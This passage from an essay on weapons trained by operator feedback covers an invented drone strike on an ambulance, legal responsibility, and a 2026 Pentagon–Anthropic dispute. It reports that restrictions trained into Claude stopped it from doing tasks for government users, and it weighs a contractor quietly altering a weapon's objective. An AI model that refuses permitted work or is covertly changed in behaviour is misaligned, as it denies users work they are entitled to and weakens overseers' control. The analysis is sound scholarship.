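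The operators who gave the feedback may also have had a different war in mind. If they judged clips from a desert exercise, where any group of civilians was unexpected, they may have wanted the munition to abort for four people. That standard might make it useless in a dense city. It is worse if the operators assumed that civilians had already left and a commander then uses the munition in a town where they haven't.

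Exports make this harder because a state that buys the munition takes over an objective that another country's operators shaped, possibly under different rules of engagement. Türkiye stated on the last day in September that nothing in the elements should be read as requiring anyone to share source code or training data. Manufacturers have understandable reasons to keep such data private, but a buyer who can't see the clips or the raters' instructions can find out what counts as "near a crowd" only by testing.

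Even a partial disclosure at handover would be useful. It could state how many people, and at what distance, made the munition abort in half of the test scenes and in nearly all of them. It could also list the cameras and kinds of terrain the tests covered, and the scenes on which the operators disagreed. A commander with that information would still be using an objective that someone else set, but could at least decide where not to use the munition.

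### Feedback during the mission

With a radio link, an operator can watch the munition's camera during an attack. If the munition turns towards a launcher beside a petrol station and the operator sees a family at the pumps, the operator can press "disapprove" and the munition breaks off. This is human control over a particular attack, and it satisfies Article 36's demand for timely intervention. The operator can see the place and knows what day it is, and so can use present facts that the earlier training lacked. This control works only if the link holds, the picture shows the family, and the operator isn't watching too many other munitions to notice them.

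All of this would also be true if the button only cancelled the dive. In a system that learns, the same press can also change the policy, as each override did in Goecks and colleagues' landing experiment. The operator knows exactly what cancelling does to the one attack, but can only guess how the policy change will affect every attack that follows.

The operator meant that the munition should not attack next to that family. The algorithm might instead learn to avoid people, petrol stations, approaches from the west or rocket launchers. If it works like Deep TAMER, it also has no way to identify which of the last few seconds' actions the operator disliked. Repeated feedback usually resolves such ambiguities, but a munition that dives once and is destroyed provides very little of it. A small update from one press will hardly change the munition's behaviour, while a large one may send it to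 its next target with a policy that no one has tested.

So learning during a mission can make a weapon more responsive to its present operator but also less predictable. The evidence from earlier tests no longer applies directly. Comparing the old and new policies could show whether it still holds, but that takes thousands of simulated runs, which nobody will do while the munition circles. If the munitions share their updates, the commander's problem of inheritance also returns, and much faster, because a button pressed thirty kilometres away may change what this munition does a minute later.

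Whether such an update would have satisfied the December draft depends on how one reads "human intervention". A human intervened by pressing the button, but didn't choose the new parameters or even know which ones would change. The stricter version that Human Rights Watch described, in which only a human can change the target and mission parameters, seems to exclude an algorithm that rewrites them in response to an operator's feedback. A government that wanted to allow such an algorithm could argue that the operator makes the change and the algorithm is just the tool.

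Designers could avoid most of the difficulty by letting feedback in flight only take options away. Pressing "disapprove" would remove that launcher from the target list, or rule out a 500-metre circle around the petrol station, and a simple program outside the network would enforce the restriction. The policy would stay as tested, and the recording would be used in the next round of training on the ground. In any given situation, the munition could then attack only what the tested policy would have attacked. The operator's feedback could still send it to other places and launchers, so the commander would have to keep the limits on area and time tight enough to account for those too.

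## A constructed case: who answers for an unlawful strike

There is no public record of a strike by a weapon with a learned reward model, so this case is invented. An army wants an autonomous drone to hunt truck-mounted rocket launchers, which drive off within minutes of firing. Forty operators each rate the same 250 clips of simulated attacks as bad, fair or good. Thirty-four favour attacks in which the drone dives as soon as it finds a likely target. The other six favour those in which it first circles for eight seconds to see the vehicle from the side, and they explain why in written comments. A contractor labels each clip with the rating that most operators gave it, fits a reward model to the labels and uses it to train the drone's policy. Only four clips show an ambulance, always from the side and in daylight.

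Testers run 3,000 simulated attacks in similar scenes, and the drone never hits a wrong target. One of the three officials who must sign under Directive 3000.09 approves it for use. Months later a commander receives a report of a launcher and sends the drone over a road for thirty minutes at dusk. Jamming cuts the radio link. The drone finds a long vehicle under some trees, dives at once, and kills an ambulance crew and two patients. The ambulance had red crosses on its sides but none on its roof, so the drone would have seen them if it had circled.

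The strike was probably unlawful. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check the target, and circling for eight seconds was feasible. It is much harder to say who should answer for the strike.

### What each of them knew

| | Knew | Could foresee | Could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | What the clips showed | Hasty attacks, if someone had told them how the army would use the ratings | Their own ratings |
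| Contractor | The 34–6 split, the six comments, the shortage of ambulance clips | Confusion between vehicles that look alike from above | The clips, the labels and the training |
| Testers | The results and the scenes behind them | Failures in conditions they hadn't tried | The scenes, and whether the drone passed |
| Official | The test report, but not the comments | Occasional mistakes by a fast weapon | The terms of approval |
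| Commander | The road, the report of a launcher, and a reliability figure of 99.9% | Ambulances on a road near the fighting | The time, the place and the choice of weapon |

Nobody knew enough to satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition. The contractor knew most about the danger but nothing about the road, and the commander, who knew the road, was unaware of the danger. The 99.9% figure fairly summarizes 3,000 clean runs in daylight, but nobody told the commander that it didn't cover dusk.

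### Crimes and commanders

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, intentionally directing an attack against a marked ambulance is a war crime. The commander meant to destroy a launcher, and the others intended even less. The United States isn't a member of the court, but its military has reasoned in much the same way. In 2015 the crew of a US gunship mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building held by the Taliban and attacked it, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime, and the general in charge said the attack was unintentional and so not a war crime.

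Some courts accept less than intent. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. A reckless person sees a serious risk and goes ahead anyway. A contractor's engineer who read the six comments and ignored them comes closest to that description. But the engineer didn't decide on any attack, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that the comments made a strike on an ambulance seem likely. US military law also punishes negligent dereliction of duty. A tester who skipped a required night test might be guilty of that, but the engineer, a civilian in an office at home, generally wouldn't be subject to military law.

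Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and a drone can't commit one. It also wouldn't apply if a soldier had made the same mistake in good faith. It could apply if human subordinates committed a crime, for example by knowingly sending the drone against ambulances.

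If the commander sent the same drone down the same road the next evening, knowing what it did in the first strike, that decision would be much easier to call reckless than the first one.

### The state and the manufacturer

State responsibility doesn't depend on finding a guilty person. Under the general rules of international law, a state answers for its armed forces and officials, and for people acting on its instructions. The operators, testers, official and commander all work for one state, and the contractor probably acts on its instructions, so it doesn't matter which of them made the decisive mistake. But the state is responsible only if it broke a rule. It could argue that the commander made an honest and reasonable mistake, and lawyers disagree about whether such a mistake breaks the rules on attacks. The missing eight seconds are the best answer to that argument, because checking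 the target is a separate duty.

Enforcement is weaker. The families usually can't sue a foreign state over its military operations, and an international court needs the state's consent to hear the case.

Product liability seems to suit a claim about a badly designed drone. The families would argue that the design was defective because circling first was a safer alternative available at little cost. In the United States, the contractor has a defence that the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). It protects a military supplier if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned the government about dangers that only the supplier knew of. A learned objective makes this defence harder to use because nobody specified when the drone should circle. The warning requirement is also a problem for the contractor, which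 did not tell the government about the six comments.

The families would probably lose in court anyway. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing 290 people. A federal appeals court dismissed claims against both the government and the makers of the ship's air-defence system because the harm arose from combat.

A new European Union directive on product liability covers products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the software's ability to keep learning a factor in whether it is defective. Judges can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. Those rules suit learned objectives well, but a court would be unlikely to apply them to a weapon fired in a war.

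### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. A machine that learns changes its own rules as it gains experience, so eventually neither its maker nor its user can predict or control it. Society then has to give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly answer for some of what they do.

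Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. He argued that the programmers can't be blamed for choices the weapon makes from its own experience, especially if they warned that it might attack the wrong target, and that the commander can't be blamed for choices the orders didn't determine. Punishing the weapon would be meaningless because it can't suffer. Since fighting a war justly requires someone to be answerable for each death, Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) adds a practical worry about losing accountability, which has long deterred people from causing harm.

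Operator feedback strengthens part of this argument. With a hand-written reward, investigators can at least find the engineer who chose the penalty for a wrong target. In this case nobody chose the penalty, because thirty-four people expressed a preference for quick attacks and a fitting procedure turned that into a trade-off between speed and certainty that none of them saw.

But Matthias was writing about machines that keep learning in use. The drone's policy was fixed before the tests, so the contractor could have tested it repeatedly at dusk. Blame also doesn't require anyone to have predicted the strike on this particular ambulance. People can foresee that a drone trained to hurry will sometimes misidentify vehicles, just as a company that pays drivers by the delivery can foresee speeding. Learning from feedback also leaves more evidence of human choices than ordinary reinforcement learning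 does, because the ratings record the preference for speed.

So it seems fair to blame the contractor for ignoring the comments and the testers for never testing at dusk. Both were careless, but neither is likely to have committed a war crime. This is closer to the gap that Zampaglione and colleagues describe, in which moral and legal responsibility don't coincide. Carelessness also causes deaths in war when no learning machine is involved, as Kunduz showed. A learned objective spreads the carelessness over more people and makes each person's part harder to see.

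### Sharing responsibility or accepting it in advance

One reply to Sparrow is that responsibility can be shared, so he is wrong to look for a single culprit. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that developers and the whole chain of command share it, because each of them limits what the weapon can do. That describes the invented case well, since the contractor set the labels, the testers set the scenes, and the official could have required a second look.

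Sharing responsibility among the forty operators works better for blame, discipline and compensation than for criminal law. A court can divide compensation among them, but it can't combine their small mistakes into one guilty mind. Sharing also becomes less convincing as the group grows. Each operator gave 250 of the 10,000 ratings and may have assumed that the other 39, or the testers, would catch any error.

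Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed another reply, that an autonomous weapon should be used only if a person of high enough rank has agreed in advance to answer for whatever it does. The directive's signatures already come fairly close to this, although the officials who sign don't promise to take the blame.

Soldiers accept responsibility for mistakes they didn't intend. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes authorising an attack as a US Army platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009. Snipers, a machine-gun team and radio intercepts had all indicated the enemy's presence, but the fire hit the wrong location and wounded two American soldiers. Ramos told the commander at once that it was "my decision and my responsibility".

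The commander in the invented case could say the same, but with weaker grounds. Ramos knew the people who reported the enemy and could have asked the snipers exactly what they saw. The drone's commander had never met the forty operators and didn't know that six of them had objected.

The main difficulty with accepting responsibility in advance is that every retraining can change what the weapon will do. A promise to answer for a weapon means something when the person making it knows roughly how the weapon will behave. The acceptance would therefore have to name a particular version of the policy and lapse when the contractor replaces it. Even then, an official can agree to resign, face an inquiry or explain the strike to the families, but no one can become criminally guilty just by agreeing to it.

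### Liability without a culprit

Autonomous weapons may do things that look like war crimes although nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. Criminal law is of little use in such cases, so in 2016 Rebecca Crootof proposed adding "war torts", serious violations of the law of war for which the state has to pay. Crootof modelled the idea on accident law, which developed alongside industrial machinery and lets injured people recover money without proving a crime. In 2022 Crootof extended it to civilian harm from lawful attacks, which would remove the need to argue about whether the commander's mistake was reasonable.

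Learned objectives make this proposal more attractive. The families wouldn't have to show which ratings led the drone to hurry, or whether the contractor or the testers were at fault. The state hired the contractor, supplied the operators and launched the drone, so only the state could have brought together all the knowledge in the table. If it has to pay every time, it has a reason to bring that knowledge together.

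One objection is that a rich state might treat the payments as a running cost. Another is that the families would receive money without any acknowledgement that anybody did wrong. If the army had bought the drone abroad, with an objective shaped by another country's operators, it would be paying for the results of their standards. It could try to recover the money from the seller, but that would again require working out which ratings caused the strike. States would also have to agree to the scheme, though they do sometimes pay without admitting fault. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the people killed on the Iranian airliner, while denying legal liability.

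### What the records can prove

Besides the drone's flight recording, investigators would need every rating, with the operator who gave it, the date, the instructions and exactly what was on the screen. They would also need each version of the reward model and the policy, with the data, software and settings that produced it. Without these records, they couldn't reproduce the system that flew the drone.

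With them, they could locate the fault step by step. They would first check how the drone classified the vehicle. If it classified the ambulance as a launcher with high confidence, the recognition network failed. If its confidence was low and it dived anyway, they would use the saved reward model to score both diving and circling in the same scene. A higher score for circling would mean that the contractor's training hadn't taught the policy its objective properly. A higher score for diving would point to a fault in the objective itself, and so in the choice of clips, the ratings or the way the contractor combined them.

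Investigators can't tell from the log which ratings caused the dive. If they delete the ratings of one of the 34 operators who favoured speed and retrain, the majority on each clip is still 33 to 6, so the labels stay the same and the new drone dives too. The same is true for each of the 34, so by this test none of them made any difference, although together they plainly did. Investigators would have to delete the ratings of 29 of the 34 before the six became a majority.

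Training is also partly random, so a fair comparison needs many runs. If 19 of 20 drones trained on all the ratings dive at the ambulance, but only 4 of 20 do so when the contractor adds fifty clips of ambulances at dusk, that is good evidence that the lack of those clips mattered. Investigators can learn about groups of ratings and the contractor's decisions from such tests, but they seldom learn much about a single "good" rating from one person.

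When the contractor overruled the six dissenters, somebody should have written a short note of who decided this and why. That note may be the most useful record. Others can check a reason such as "they misunderstood the task", but "they were outvoted" is a weak reason because, as the crowd experiments showed, careful people can be in the minority. A written reason also shows what the contractor knew, which matters for recklessness and the duty to warn. In the invented case, the software took the majority automatically, so there may have been no decision to record.

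Good records can be used against the people who keep them. Operators who expect a prosecutor to read their ratings may mark everything "fair", and a contractor may prefer not to collect comments. An army could let operators rate under code numbers that only an investigator may match to names. It could also make collecting comments a term of the contract, so that a missing file counts against the contractor.

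### Who may change the objective later

After the strike, the army wants the drone to circle before every attack, but it may not be able to make that change because the contractor has the training software. The contractor could refuse, or could slip in changes that the army didn't ask for. A supplier's influence over its models came before two courts in 2026, in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an American AI company. The dispute concerns Claude, a general-purpose language model, so neither ruling deals with weapons that learn from operators. But Anthropic, like the contractor, decides what its product learns to do and to refuse.

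The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out such warfare reliably. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. When Anthropic refused to permit all lawful uses in February 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

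The government's case is based on Anthropic's control over Claude. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that the company's leadership had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if it intends no sabotage. It believes that officials who answer to the President and the public should make decisions about war.

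Anthropic replied that its limits were open terms in a contract that it couldn't enforce technically, and that the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere. On 27 August the California court ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A new version must completely replace the old one, and the Pentagon tests each version before use. By then the government had backed away from its claim about access and relied instead on a lack of trust. The court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system.

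The second law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) stresses that Anthropic admits to training restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. (The California court looked at one such incident, at a public health agency that was using the commercial version, and found no sign of malice.)

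Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the rest of the opinion, reports that the majority didn't doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought motive irrelevant. On access, the majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version and that the Pentagon can't use systems "trapped in amber". Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront" enforcement of limits on use.

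The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. A supplier with no power over the copy the Pentagon already runs can still have a great deal of power over the next one. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law.

Both designations are still in dispute. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal the August ruling. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the other case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. No decision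 had been reported by early December, so the September ruling stands for now.

The contractor in the invented case has the same kind of power. It can't access the drones already in the field, but it handles every round of retraining. Suppose it trains the next version to hold its fire whenever a vehicle's sides aren't visible, and tells the army so. On the majority's reading, that might count as manipulating the drone to deny a function, however good the motive, but on Henderson's it wouldn't, because the contractor was open about it. The majority's worry still has some force, since a commander relying on the drone to stop a launcher needs to know when it won't fire. Testing each version helps only if the testers think of the right scenes, and in this case they didn't think to test at dusk.

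An army can reduce its dependence on the contractor by owning the ratings, the reward model and the training software, so that another firm could take over. It can also require a named official to approve each change, much as the White House memorandum NSPM-11 already does for material changes by companies. But if the army alone decides what the drone should pursue, and overrules a contractor who wanted it to circle, it will find it much harder to blame the contractor if the drone hits another ambulance.
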